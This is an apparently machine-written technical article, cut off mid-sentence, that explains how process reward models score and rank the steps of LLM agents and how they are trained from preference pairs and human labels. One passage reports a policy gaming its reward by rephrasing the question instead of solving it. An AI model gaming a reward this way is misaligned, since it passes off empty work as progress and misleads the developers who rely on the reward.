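# How process reward models score the steps of LLM agents and guide their search

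## Agents, steps and reward models

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step another model takes in a task. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores only the finished attempt. Researchers first built both for language models that solve mathematics problems. Since about 2025 they have also trained PRMs for agents, which are language models that work with websites, software tools or code repositories over many turns. A PRM for an agent takes the agent's situation and a possible next action as input, and scores that action.

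### The agent loop

"Agent" has no agreed definition, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its Claude models, offers a workable one. It defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside services or sending messages to other agents.

An LLM agent works in a loop. It receives an observation and chooses an action, the environment returns a new observation, and this repeats until the agent stops or runs out of turns. In *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025), a web agent receives a text outline of the page's elements, sometimes with a screenshot, and replies with browser commands such as click, scroll and type. Many agents also write out some reasoning before they act, a pattern that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes. This reasoning is added to the text the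 model reads before its next action, but it doesn't change anything on the website.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to book a refundable hotel room for under 150 dollars. The agent has entered the city and dates, and the results page shows a non-refundable room at 129 dollars with a "Book now" button, a row of filters, and a long list of other offers below. The agent has three candidate actions: click "Book now", apply the "free cancellation" filter, or scroll down. The site has the user's card on file, so clicking "Book now" charges it immediately.

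The *state* s is everything the agent has to go on at a given step: the instruction, the history of observations and actions, and the current page. (In older reinforcement learning, the study of learning from reward, "state" usually means the true condition of the environment, which a web agent never fully sees because much of it sits on the website's server.) An *action* a is one complete move, such as a click, together with any reasoning the model writes before it. A single action may consist of hundreds of tokens, the small fragments in which a language model produces text. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) therefore separates two levels of decision, the turn and the token. A step score applies to a whole turn rather than to individual tokens.

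The *policy*, π(a | s), is the model that proposes actions. It gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A *trajectory* is one attempt, from the instruction to the last action. At the end, the environment, or a person or program that checks the work, gives an outcome reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.

### What a step is worth

Three quantities from reinforcement learning say how good a step is. For a task that either succeeds or fails, they are all statements about the probability of success:

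- The *action value* Q(s, a) is the probability that the attempt succeeds if the agent takes action a in state s and the policy then chooses everything that follows.
- The *value* V(s) is the probability of success from state s before the agent has picked an action. It is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action: V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a).
- The *advantage* A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much the action changes the chance of success.

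Here are invented numbers for the hotel page, for a rather hasty policy that likes the first cheap offer it sees.

| Candidate action | Probability under the policy | Q | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click "Book now" (non-refundable) | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Apply the "free cancellation" filter | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| Scroll down | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The value of the page is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.3. Booking the wrong room lowers that chance to 0, applying the filter raises it to 0.8, and scrolling leaves it at 0.3.

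All of these numbers apply to one policy. Scrolling is worth little here because this agent will probably click on another unsuitable offer further down the page. For a careful agent that reads the cancellation terms of every room, scrolling might be worth nearly as much as the filter. A score fitted to one agent's behaviour can therefore be wrong for a better or worse agent, even on the same page.

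On a real website, Q has to be estimated. The direct way is to take the action, let the policy continue to the end of the task, and see whether it succeeds. Each continuation is called a *rollout*. If the agent applies the filter and eight out of ten rollouts from there end in a suitable booking, the estimate of Q is 0.8. This method takes many runs of the agent for every step, and it assumes that someone can reset the website to the same state before each run.

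Papers on agents often call the advantage "progress". Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, show where the name comes from. Suppose the environment responds predictably and pays no reward along the way. The value of the current state is then simply the action value of the step that led to it, and the advantage becomes

A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}),

where t counts the steps. This is the change in the chance of success from one step to the next. On a live website, where a room can sell out between two clicks, the equality holds only on average.

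Advantage also separates the quality of an action from the difficulty of the state, which a plain probability of success combines. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* that a high score in an easy state and a moderate score in a hard one may reflect equally good choices. In a week when nearly every hotel is full, the best click available might have a Q of only 0.2, but its advantage could still be positive. The distinction matters when comparing steps from different points in an attempt. It doesn't affect the choice among actions on the same page, because subtracting the same V from every candidate leaves their order unchanged.

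### Scoring outcomes and scoring steps

A reward model is a learned substitute for a judge. The best-known kind comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique developers have used to make chatbots more helpful. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one as chosen and the other as rejected. A language model with a small extra output layer then learns to score each answer with a single number, higher for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the training objective depends only on the gap between the two scores, so a score has no meaning by itself. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score well.

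An ORM for an agent reads the instruction and the complete trajectory and estimates whether the agent did what the user asked. In the hotel case, it would read the whole record, including the confirmation page, and give a low score if the room turned out to be non-refundable. A PRM reads the state and one candidate action, and can score the action before the agent takes it. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, some researchers reserve the name ORM for a model that predicts the final result after every token, while others use it for any model that judges whether a finished answer is correct, which is the meaning that suits agents.

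The distinction between process and outcome reward models comes from research on school mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on grade-school problems, and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) followed with harder problems and far more human labels. In 2025, Choudhury applied the idea to multi-turn tasks with a text-game agent, and Kim and colleagues did so with web agents. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists applications in code, robotics and agents as well as mathematics.

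The move changed what a step score means. In a written proof, a step is usually right or wrong, and a person can label it without knowing how the proof ends. Even in a proof, though, a correct step can bring the solution no closer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts PRMs by whether they predict a step's local correctness or the chance of reaching the right answer.

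Correctness is mostly not a usable standard for an agent's steps. Xi and colleagues give the example of an agent that clicks on the wrong link and then presses the back button. The click was a mistake and used up a step, but the task is as achievable as before. They also describe an agent that must leave the page to log in before it can post a comment. A judge who looked only at how close the agent is to the comment box would mark that step down, although the task is impossible without it. Scrolling past the hotel offers is neither correct nor incorrect in the way a step in a proof is. Steps like these can instead be scored by how likely the agent is to succeed afterwards, using Q or A.

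### Why agents need step scores more than mathematics does

Rewards for agents come late in a task. *TSR* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping agent that searches for the right item, opens its page, picks the right colour and then fails to click "Buy Now". It gets a reward of zero, and so does an agent that searched for the wrong item at the start, so the reward alone doesn't show that three of the first agent's four steps were fine. Long mathematical solutions have the same problem, but agent tasks are longer. In the web tasks that Kim and colleagues collected, the median attempt took about 5 steps for easy tasks, 9 for medium ones and 20 for hard ones, and some attempts took more than 40. According to Oh and colleagues, the longest agent tasks take hundreds of actions.

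The bigger difference is that agents act on things outside themselves. A model that solves an equation can write eight solutions and an ORM can pick the best, a procedure called *best-of-N* (here N = 8, and the candidates are whole attempts). The seven discarded solutions waste only some computing time. Kim and colleagues give the example of buying a plane ticket. An agent that makes eight attempts may buy eight non-refundable tickets, and picking the best attempt afterwards won't recover the money. They conclude that the choice has to be made at each step, before the purchase.

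In the hotel example, each attempt from the results page has a 0.3 chance of success, so at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94 percent. In a resettable copy of the website, a perfect ORM would find a successful attempt whenever there was one. On the live site, the same eight attempts would click "Book now" on the non-refundable room four times on average, and the user would pay for each booking. In best-of-N over single steps, the policy proposes several actions, the PRM scores them, and the agent carries out only the highest-scoring one. If the PRM picks the filter, a single attempt has an 80 percent chance of success, with no stray booking on this page, and good choices at later steps could raise that chance further.

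*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *safe* actions from *destructive* ones. Safe actions, like scrolling and filtering, change only temporary things such as the scroll position, an open menu, a ticked box or the page on display. Destructive actions, like clicking "Book now", change something that persists, such as a record on the server. Even a harmless change to a browser cookie counts as destructive, because it persists. The agent cannot always reverse a destructive action, so it may be unable to go back and try something else.

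An agent can also make its own task impossible without harming anyone. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, pushing a box against the wrong wall can leave it permanently stuck. Djuhera and colleagues show a case in which such a push looks like progress because it moves the box towards its target.

The irreversibility argument doesn't rule out ORMs when the environment can be reset, so Kim et al. go too far in saying that ORMs cannot be part of test-time algorithms for web navigation at all. Xi et al. and Oh et al. both choose among complete attempts in their experiments, which is possible because benchmark environments can start afresh each time. A coding agent that works on a copy of a repository is in much the same position, since its user can discard all but one of several versions.

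Irreversible actions also seem to be rare in practice. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on Claude, Anthropic found that only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible and that 73 percent appeared to have a human involved in some way. Claude made these classifications, and about half the calls came from software engineering, where undoing things is comparatively easy. Even if few calls are irreversible, many tasks can still include one. Booking a room, for example, takes perhaps a dozen harmless clicks and one payment. The argument for judging steps in advance is strong for agents that buy, send, submit or delete on live systems, and much weaker for agents that work in a sandbox.

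The same property makes PRMs for such agents hard to build. Training labels usually come from rollouts, which require returning to a state and trying again. Oh and colleagues note that an agent cannot do this after it has sent an email or deleted a file. This method is therefore often unavailable for the agents that most need step scores. Much of the research avoids the problem by using simulated shops, text games and copies of websites, so it is unclear how well the scores carry over to live websites.

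A step score has three uses. The agent can use it to choose its next action from several candidates, as in the hotel example. A search procedure can apply it several steps ahead to decide which lines of action to explore further. The developer can also use it as a reward in training, so that the policy itself learns to choose the filter over the "Book now" button.

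## Turning comparisons between steps into a score

All of these uses require ranking actions, and most require a number for each action. But much of the training data records only which of two actions is better. A *step-level preference pair* consists of two actions from the same state, one labelled chosen (a⁺) and the other rejected (a⁻). On the hotel page, the chosen action might be applying the "free cancellation" filter, and the rejected action might be scrolling down.

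### The pairwise loss

The standard way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It gives each action a in state s a score f(s, a), which can be any number. It then assumes that an action wins a comparison in proportion to the exponential of its score:

P(a⁺ beats a⁻ | s) = exp f(s, a⁺) / [exp f(s, a⁺) + exp f(s, a⁻)].

Dividing top and bottom by exp f(s, a⁺) gives the usual form,

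P(a⁺ beats a⁻ | s) = σ(f(s, a⁺) − f(s, a⁻)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Two equal scores give 0.5.

Training adjusts the PRM, which computes f, to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. If the pairs are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its pairs. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and negating the sum gives a loss to minimise. Each pair therefore contributes −log P to the loss.

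Suppose the PRM scores the filter 1.2 and scrolling 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so P = σ(0.8) = 0.69 and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the PRM swapped the two scores, P would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − P), so training pushes the scores more than twice as hard when their order is wrong (0.69 against 0.31). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this kind of training as logistic regression on differences in reward.

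The gap between two actions' scores reflects how predictable the label is, not how much better one action is. An action with an 80 percent chance of success may win every comparison against one with a 79 percent chance, and the labels would be the same if it had beaten one with no chance of success. If the filter wins every comparison against scrolling, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so the gap keeps growing until training ends or a penalty on large scores stops it.

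### Labels for single steps

A *pointwise* loss gives each step its own target y and does not compare steps. If the PRM outputs a probability r, the cross-entropy loss is −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)] and the squared error is (r − y)². Zheng and colleagues explain that y can be 0, 1 or a fraction in between. For the filter, y would be the 0.8 estimated from rollouts. If the PRM outputs r = 0.6, the squared error is 0.04 and the cross-entropy is 0.59. Both losses are smallest at r = 0.8, so pointwise training can fit the actual chance of success.

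Developers who have numerical scores for steps often reduce them to pairwise preferences anyway. *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), for example, compares the estimated action values of two steps from the same state to form its preferences. This seems wasteful, because 0.8 against 0 and 0.8 against 0.75 both become "the first is better". *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) argues that the conversion can also remove biases from rating on an absolute scale.

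Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) make that defence precise in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. They assume that the reward is the sum of a part that depends on the action and a part, b(s), that depends only on the state. When nearly every hotel is full, for example, b(s) is low for the whole page. A pointwise model has to account for b(s), and if it can't, the error distorts its estimates of the actions. b(s) cancels when the reward for one action is subtracted from the reward for another on the same page. For a finite set of candidate models, they prove an error bound for pairwise training without the distortion term that appears in the pointwise bound.

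The advantage isn't general, and Lee and colleagues find that either method can do better for linear models. In their simulations, pointwise training chose better actions when b(s) was zero and the data held few informative comparisons, but pairwise training overtook it as b(s) grew. They also trained both kinds of scorer to pick the best of 1,000 chatbot responses to a prompt. Pairwise training was reliably better with 64 or more labelled responses per prompt. With 512, it reduced the shortfall from the best response by 10 to 24 percent, depending on which reward model supplied the labels. Few agent datasets are likely to hold 64 candidate actions for the same page.

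Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2025) made a comparison closer to agents in *MASPRM*. Their system consists of several language models in fixed roles, such as planner, solver and verifier, which pass messages to one another to answer mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They trained PRMs on the same rollouts with either the Bradley–Terry loss or squared error and used each to guide the same search. The Bradley–Terry version gave more correct answers in all eight comparisons (four datasets and two sizes of PRM), by 0.3 to 9.6 percentage points. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on 100 competition problems and got 16 correct against 15 with one type of model and 13 against 10 with another, differences too small to show which loss is better.

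### What pairs leave undetermined

Pairwise training has a cost that these averages hide. Take any function c(s) that depends only on the state, and add it to every score: f′(s, a) = f(s, a) + c(s). For two actions in the same state,

f′(s, a⁺) − f′(s, a⁻) = f(s, a⁺) + c(s) − f(s, a⁻) − c(s) = f(s, a⁺) − f(s, a⁻).

The term b(s) cancels out of the gap, so it doesn't affect P or the loss, and training on pairs from the same state can't learn it. Such pairs rank the actions available in that state, but they don't show whether one state is better than another.

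This does no harm when the agent only chooses among actions on one page, but it can in *beam search*, which extends several partial attempts at once, pools all their possible next steps and keeps the few with the highest scores. For example, a search might have two attempts under way in a resettable copy of the hotel website. One is on the results page, where the PRM scores the filter at 1.2 and scrolling at 0.4. The other has reached a hotel with only non-refundable rooms, where the PRM scores the back button at 2.0 and reloading the page at 1.5. If the search keeps two steps, it keeps the back button and the reload, and abandons the results page. Subtracting 2 from both scores on the second page would leave the training loss unchanged, but those scores would become 0 and −0.5, and the search would keep the filter and the scroll instead.

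*Monte Carlo tree search* has the same weakness. It builds a tree of possible continuations and decides where to look next by averaging the scores found deep in each branch, even though those scores come from many different states.

Yazdani and colleagues nevertheless train only on sibling steps and then use the scores in both kinds of search. On grade-school mathematics, tree search with their larger PRM reached 82.9 percent with the Bradley–Terry loss and 73.3 percent with squared error, so the undetermined constant evidently didn't ruin the search. This is probably because one network scores every state, and similar states get similar constants even though the loss doesn't require it. Their branches are all attempts at the same question and last three or four turns. A web agent's branches can end on pages that have little in common, so there is less reason to expect the constants to agree.

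*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effect in use, rather than by its raw scores. But accuracy on held-out pairs can't reveal a bad c(s) if each pair also comes from a single state. One remedy is to train on a weighted mixture of the pointwise and pairwise losses, as Lee and colleagues do in their simulations. They choose the weight by cross-validation, and the mixture performs almost as well as the better of the two methods except when the data contain no comparisons between the kinds of action that matter.

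### Ranking the steps of a whole attempt

Another remedy is to compare steps from different points in an attempt. Li and Li (2024) do this for mathematics with the Process Q-value Model, introduced in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*. They assume that a very good solver usually continues correctly from a correct state and rarely recovers from a wrong one. It follows that the chance of success rises with each correct step, falls with each wrong one, and is much higher after correct steps than after wrong ones. When they used a large Llama model as the solver, its estimated chance of success was generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones.

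Their loss trains the PRM to reproduce this order. Let C be the correct steps of a solution, W the wrong ones, and Q_t the PRM's score for step t, expressed as log-odds. (Log-odds are what the sigmoid turns into a probability, so a score of 0 means 50 percent.) For each correct step t, the loss contains the term

−log [ exp Q_t / ( Σ exp Q_q + Σ exp(Q_w + ζ) ) ],

where q runs over the starting point and the correct steps up to and including t, and w runs over all the wrong steps. The loss falls when a correct step scores higher than the correct steps before it and much higher than every wrong step. The margin ζ makes wrong steps count as if their scores were higher than they are. Suppose the start scores 0, the first correct step 1 and a single wrong step −2. The term for the correct step is 0.35 without a margin and 1.41 with ζ = 4, so the margin keeps pushing the wrong step down after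 the order is already right.

Li and Li fix the score of the starting point at 0. This puts all the steps in attempts at one problem on a common scale, which sibling pairs alone don't do. It also sets every problem's starting chance of success at 50 percent, regardless of difficulty, so scores from different problems still can't be compared.

They tested the PRM by having it choose the best of up to 128 complete solutions, each scored by its weakest step. With solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 500 competition-level problems, accuracy was 51.4 percent, against 39.8 percent for a PRM trained with cross-entropy on the same data. With two smaller solvers, the best gains were 2 to 3 points. The margin accounts for much of the improvement. In separate runs on slightly less data, the version without a margin (ζ = 0) scored 36.4 and 28.0 percent with the smaller solvers, below the 42.0 and 37.0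 percent that cross-entropy reached in the main experiment.

The assumption about wrong steps fits proofs better than websites, where an agent can undo a wrong click with the back button. Li and Li's training data label every step after the first error as wrong. Their results suggest that these labels are unreliable even in mathematics, since a version of the loss that also ranked the wrong steps against each other mostly did worse.

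### A score from the policy's own probabilities

A PRM doesn't need a separate output layer. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a policy directly on preference pairs, and a score can be read off the result. Suppose a policy maximises its expected score but pays a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from a reference policy π_ref. The best such policy is

π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp(f(s, a)/β) / Z(s),

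where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

f(s, a) = β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] + β log Z(s).

The last term depends only on the state, so it cancels when siblings are compared and can be dropped. The remaining term, β log(π/π_ref), is the form Liu and colleagues give for an "implicit" reward model, in which an action scores well if training has made it more probable.

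The hasty hotel policy chose "Book now" with probability 0.5, the filter with 0.3 and scrolling with 0.2. If DPO training changes these to 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, then with β = 1 the scores are −1.61, 0.69 and 0.41. The filter scores 2.30 higher than "Book now", which corresponds to a 91 percent chance that the filter is preferred.

This form fixes the constant c(s), but scores from different states still can't be compared. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so if one action has become more probable, another must have become less probable. Actions can therefore have positive scores even on a page from which the task is hopeless. An advantage of this form is that labels for whole answers can be enough for training, because the log-ratio of a whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its parts. Liu and colleagues describe a method, ImplicitPRM, that trains on such labels and obtains step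 scores from the log-ratios.

### Models that only name a winner

A *comparative PRM* reads two candidate actions and picks the better one. The web reward model in *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026), for example, receives the task, the history, the current page and two candidate actions, and learns to output the preferred action. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (2026) compares its own model to WebArbiter, another comparative PRM. Seeing both actions lets a comparative PRM focus on their differences, but its choices across pairs may not be consistent with any set of scores.

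If every action has a score, preferences are *transitive*, meaning that if the filter beats scrolling and scrolling beats "Book now", then the filter beats "Book now". A comparative model can violate this, perhaps because it judges each pair on a different consideration. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitivity among the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model that often fail in practice, along with the assumption that a single number determines every preference.

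Suppose a model prefers the filter to scrolling, scrolling to "Book now", and "Book now" to the filter. In a knockout contest, the order of the matches then decides the winner. If the first match is between the filter and scrolling, the filter wins but then loses to "Book now", and the agent charges the user's card. If the first match is between "Book now" and scrolling, scrolling wins but then loses to the filter.

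Comparing every pair avoids dependence on the order of comparison, but N candidates need N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 28 for eight candidates. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which ranks complete attempts by coding agents, uses a tournament schedule that needs only 20 for eight. It then fits a Bradley–Terry score to each attempt and re-centres the scores, since only their relative values matter. A penalty on large scores keeps the fit finite when one attempt wins all its comparisons. If the verdicts form a perfect three-way cycle, such a fit gives all three candidates the same score. This is a reasonable summary, but the scores don't show whether the verdicts were contradictory or tied.

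Comparative models can also have *position bias*, a tendency to favour whichever candidate comes first, or whichever comes second. Suppose that without bias the model would favour the filter over scrolling by 0.8 in log-odds, but it adds 1.0 to the log-odds of whichever candidate comes first. If the filter comes first, its log-odds of winning are 1.8, a probability of 0.86. If it comes second, they are −0.2, a probability of 0.45, so scrolling wins. Averaging the two log-odds gives 0.8 again. Running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results therefore removes a constant bias, but requires twice as many comparisons. If the model names only a winner, without a probability, a disagreement between the two orders at least shows that the choice is unreliable.

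*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, trains a model to compare two responses and randomizes whether the better one comes first or second, so that position doesn't predict the label. Training then gives the model no reason to favor one position, but doesn't force it to give the same answer in both orders. The report also trains a second model that scores each response alone, so position can't bias it. The report uses the second model's scores for reinforcement learning and both models for evaluation.

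Tree search can use comparisons without turning them into scores. *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search* replaces the numerical rule that ordinary tree search uses to choose between options with one based on comparisons. In each round, it follows two options at every branching point instead of one, then compares the resulting rollouts.

### Correct, likely to succeed, or making progress

None of these losses defines what makes the chosen action better. A label can mean that the step is correct, that it leaves a high chance of success, or that it raises the chance of success. The last two can rank actions differently. For example, one action might raise the chance of success from 60 to 65 percent, while another, in a different state, raises it from 20 to 45 percent. The first has the higher action value (0.65 against 0.45), but the second makes more progress (0.25 against 0.05). A judge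 labeling steps for correctness might approve both.

Telling whether the labels measure action value or advantage requires comparing two actions from different states, where the chance of success before the step differs. Action value and advantage rank actions from the same state in the same order, so comparing those actions can't distinguish the two. The choice between them matters when a search pools steps from several states or when a developer uses the scores as training rewards.

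Pairs are better suited to measuring progress than value in one respect. Lee and colleagues centre the scores by subtracting the policy's average score in each state, which removes c(s). If the PRM scores the filter at 1.2, scrolling at 0.4 and "Book now" at −1.0, the average under the hasty policy is −0.06, and the centred scores are 1.26, 0.46 and −0.94. Like advantages, they average to zero under the policy. They aren't yet changes in probability, because their scale still comes from the labels. Centring also can't recover how promising the page is.

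Progress is harder to measure than value because it is the difference between two noisy estimates. With eight rollouts before the step and eight after it, the standard error of a rise from 20 to 45 percent is about 23 points, nearly as large as the rise itself. The rise from 60 to 65 percent would be indistinguishable from noise.

Both quantities also depend on which policy continues the task after the step, so the choice of that policy determines how clearly rollouts separate good steps from bad ones. An expert succeeds after either the filter or the scroll and a very poor agent fails, so their rollouts don't distinguish the two steps. Only the rollouts of a policy of middling ability do, because whether it succeeds depends on the step.

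### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) were the first to state the progress view in full, in *Rewarding Progress*. At the time, PRMs with automatic labels improved on ORMs by only 1 or 2 percent when used as training rewards. Setlur and colleagues argued that these PRMs measured the wrong quantity. In their example, a beam search can keep only two states. If the search ranks steps by action value, it keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05, because that step starts from a promising state, and discards one that raises the chance by 0.20 from a weaker state.

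They don't propose to rank by progress alone, which would ignore how likely an attempt is to succeed. Their score for a step is

Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a).

The first term is the action value under π, the policy being improved. The second is α times the advantage under another policy μ, called the *prover*. If for simplicity we use the same policy for both terms in the example above, the two actions score 0.65 + 0.05α and 0.45 + 0.25α. They tie at α = 1, and above that the action that makes more progress scores higher.

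The prover has to differ from π, because the standard reinforcement learning update already uses π's own advantages, and adding them again brings no new information. The prover also has to separate good steps from bad ones without ranking them very differently from π. In a simplified setting, Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on improvement that grows with how widely the prover's advantages vary across π's actions, and shrinks when the prover and π disagree too much about which actions are good.

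One convenient prover samples K complete solutions from π and keeps the best. With a perfect judge, its chance of success is 1 − (1 − Q)^K. If π succeeds 5 percent of the time from one step and 20 percent from another, the gap between them is 15 points. With K = 4, the chances rise to 19 and 59 percent, a gap of 40 points. With K = 32, they are 81 and nearly 100 percent, and the gap shrinks to 19 points. With K = 128, the gap is almost zero.

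Setlur and colleagues tested Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on competition mathematics. For each model, they sampled solutions, ran further rollouts from points along them to estimate the chance of success, and trained PRMs with cross-entropy to predict those estimates. They compared beam search using the combined score with an ORM that picked the best of N complete solutions. The best-known evidence for the progress view therefore comes from PRMs trained on pointwise estimates rather than on pairs.

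Beam search was more than 8 percent more accurate for the same computation. The saving in computation is given as 1.5 to 5 times in the paper's summary, but as 10 times for the two smaller models and 5 times for the largest in its results section. The saving was about 8 times compared with beam search on action value alone, which is a more direct test of adding progress. For the smallest model, K = 4 was a better prover than K = 2 or K = 32. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the larger model itself.

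In reinforcement learning, rewarding progress as well as the outcome gave over 7 percent higher accuracy than rewarding the outcome alone, and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training samples. The weakest model was the best prover, even for the 9-billion-parameter policy. When Setlur and colleagues instead rewarded the action value of a strong prover, the policy learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can solve a problem just as well after a pointless restatement, so the restatement received a high reward every time.

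Strong provers might be more useful for agents than they are in mathematics. A capable math solver can ignore a bad line and start again, so almost no step affects its chance of success. On the hotel page, an expert could recover from scrolling but not from a non-refundable booking. An expert's rollouts would therefore still show that "Book now" is a bad action, but would give little information about ordinary navigation. AgentPRM, by Xi and colleagues, applies the progress idea to agents and learns both action values and advantages.

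## Preference labels from people and from rules

A training loss needs labels, so a person or program must first decide which steps are good. Researchers began by asking people to mark every step. For agents, researchers more often collect human demonstrations of the right action and then look for a wrong action to compare with each one.

### People marking every step

The standard example of human step labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2023. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, one step per line, and labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. The labellers knew the correct final answer but saw no reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one route to it.

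The marks combine correctness with progress. The labelling instructions define a neutral step as correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also moves the solution forward. Every other step is negative, including a correct step that contains a calculation too hard to check at a glance. On the hotel page, applying the filter would be positive, scrolling neutral and clicking "Book now" negative. The difference between positive and neutral hardly mattered when the PRM chose among whole solutions. Counting neutral steps as good gave 78.2 percent correct answers, and counting them as bad gave 77.4 percent.

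At first, labellers saw several alternative next steps at each point and marked all of them, which is close to the format that pairwise training needs. If every alternative was bad, they could write their own step. But many of the alternatives repeated one another, and solutions could continue for many sensible steps without making progress. After about 40,000 labels, Lightman and colleagues switched to showing labellers complete solutions, which they read until the first negative step. The other 95 percent of the dataset therefore contains few competing steps from the same state.

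The researchers also chose which solutions to show the labellers. In each of ten rounds, they generated many solutions, ranked them with the latest PRM and picked the highest-scoring ones that ended in a wrong answer. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions, so labelling them corrects its mistakes. Only 13 percent of the solutions in these rounds reached the right answer, although 74 percent of the steps were correct. In a smaller simulation, with the large PRM standing in for the labellers, uniform sampling needed about 2.6 times as much data as this selection method. The researchers retrained the selecting model between rounds in the real project, but retraining it brought no benefit in the simulation.

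Before the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75 percent of a 30-question test. In total they produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After the researchers removed quality checks and unfinished work, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained.

When the resulting PRM chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, its choice was correct on 78.2 percent of 500 held-out problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, it reached 72.9 percent, against 63.8 percent for an ORM and 61.3 percent for a majority vote. The two reward models are hard to compare directly because they learned from different solutions and the ORM's training set was about ten times larger. Lightman and colleagues therefore also trained small reward models on identical solutions, using the large PRM to supply either step labels or a single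 label for the whole solution. The models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. This is better evidence for the value of step labels, although the labels came from a model trained on human labels rather than directly from people.

Few researchers now build training sets from people's step labels, because these are expensive and people often disagree about them. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* that the makers of ProcessBench, a later test of error-finding in mathematics, discarded 30 percent of their annotated solutions because agreement was too low. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) names estimates from rollouts and automated judging as the two main replacements. Researchers now use PRM800K mostly as a baseline.

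### Demonstrations as preferences

Someone who can't say exactly how good a click is can usually still complete the whole task, such as booking a room. The WebPRM Collection, which Kim and colleagues built to train their Web-Shepherd model, relies on this ability. They started from 50 websites that allow automated browsing. Annotators took a three-hour course on the recording tool and on how agents browse differently from people. Each then received three or four websites and wrote 20 tasks per site: 5 easy, 10 medium and 5 hard.

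The annotators carried out their own tasks while the tool recorded every page and action. They also wrote a short program for each task to check whether an attempt had succeeded, and revised it if it rejected their own demonstration. A panel of ten people reviewed the results and threw out vague instructions and demonstrations that nobody could reproduce, which removed 15 percent of the data and left 851 tasks.

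Every action in these demonstrations counts as chosen. To get rejected actions for the same page, Kim and colleagues sampled candidates from several models, including GPT-4o-mini, which they used specifically to propose actions different from the expert's, and a small model they had fine-tuned on the demonstrations. A set of rules then removed candidates that might be valid. For example, clicking on a search box and typing into it don't count as chosen and rejected, because they may be the same move in a different order. Up to five rejected actions remained for each chosen one.

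The result was 30,960 rejected actions for 9,473 chosen ones. Each rejected action forms one pair with a chosen action, which gives about 31,000 pairs. The 40,000 "preference pairs" in the paper's summary seem to be the sum of the two counts.

These labels rest on the assumption that whatever the expert did not do is worse, apart from the cases that the rules catch. Suppose the annotator on the hotel page scrolls down, because refundable rooms are usually a little further on, and finds one. Scrolling becomes the chosen action, and one of the models proposes the "free cancellation" filter. The rule for scrolling treats any candidate of a different type as wrong, so the dataset ranks scrolling above the filter. But the filter gives the hasty policy a much better chance of success. It is a *false negative*, a valid action labeled "rejected".

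The order of actions causes a similar problem. An agent can set the cancellation filter or the price filter first. If the expert starts with cancellation, starting with the price filter is likely to be labeled as rejected, because it is a click on a different element with a different effect. The pairs don't allow for different orders, but the checklists of subgoals that Kim and colleagues also made for each task do. They merge such steps into a single item, "filtering", so that order doesn't matter.

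It is possible to work out what a PRM learns from pairs of this kind. Let e(a) be the share of experts who take action a in some state, and q(a) the share of proposals for a among the models that supply the rejected actions. Pairs with a chosen and b rejected then turn up in proportion to e(a)q(b), and the opposite pairs in proportion to e(b)q(a). Without any filtering, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when

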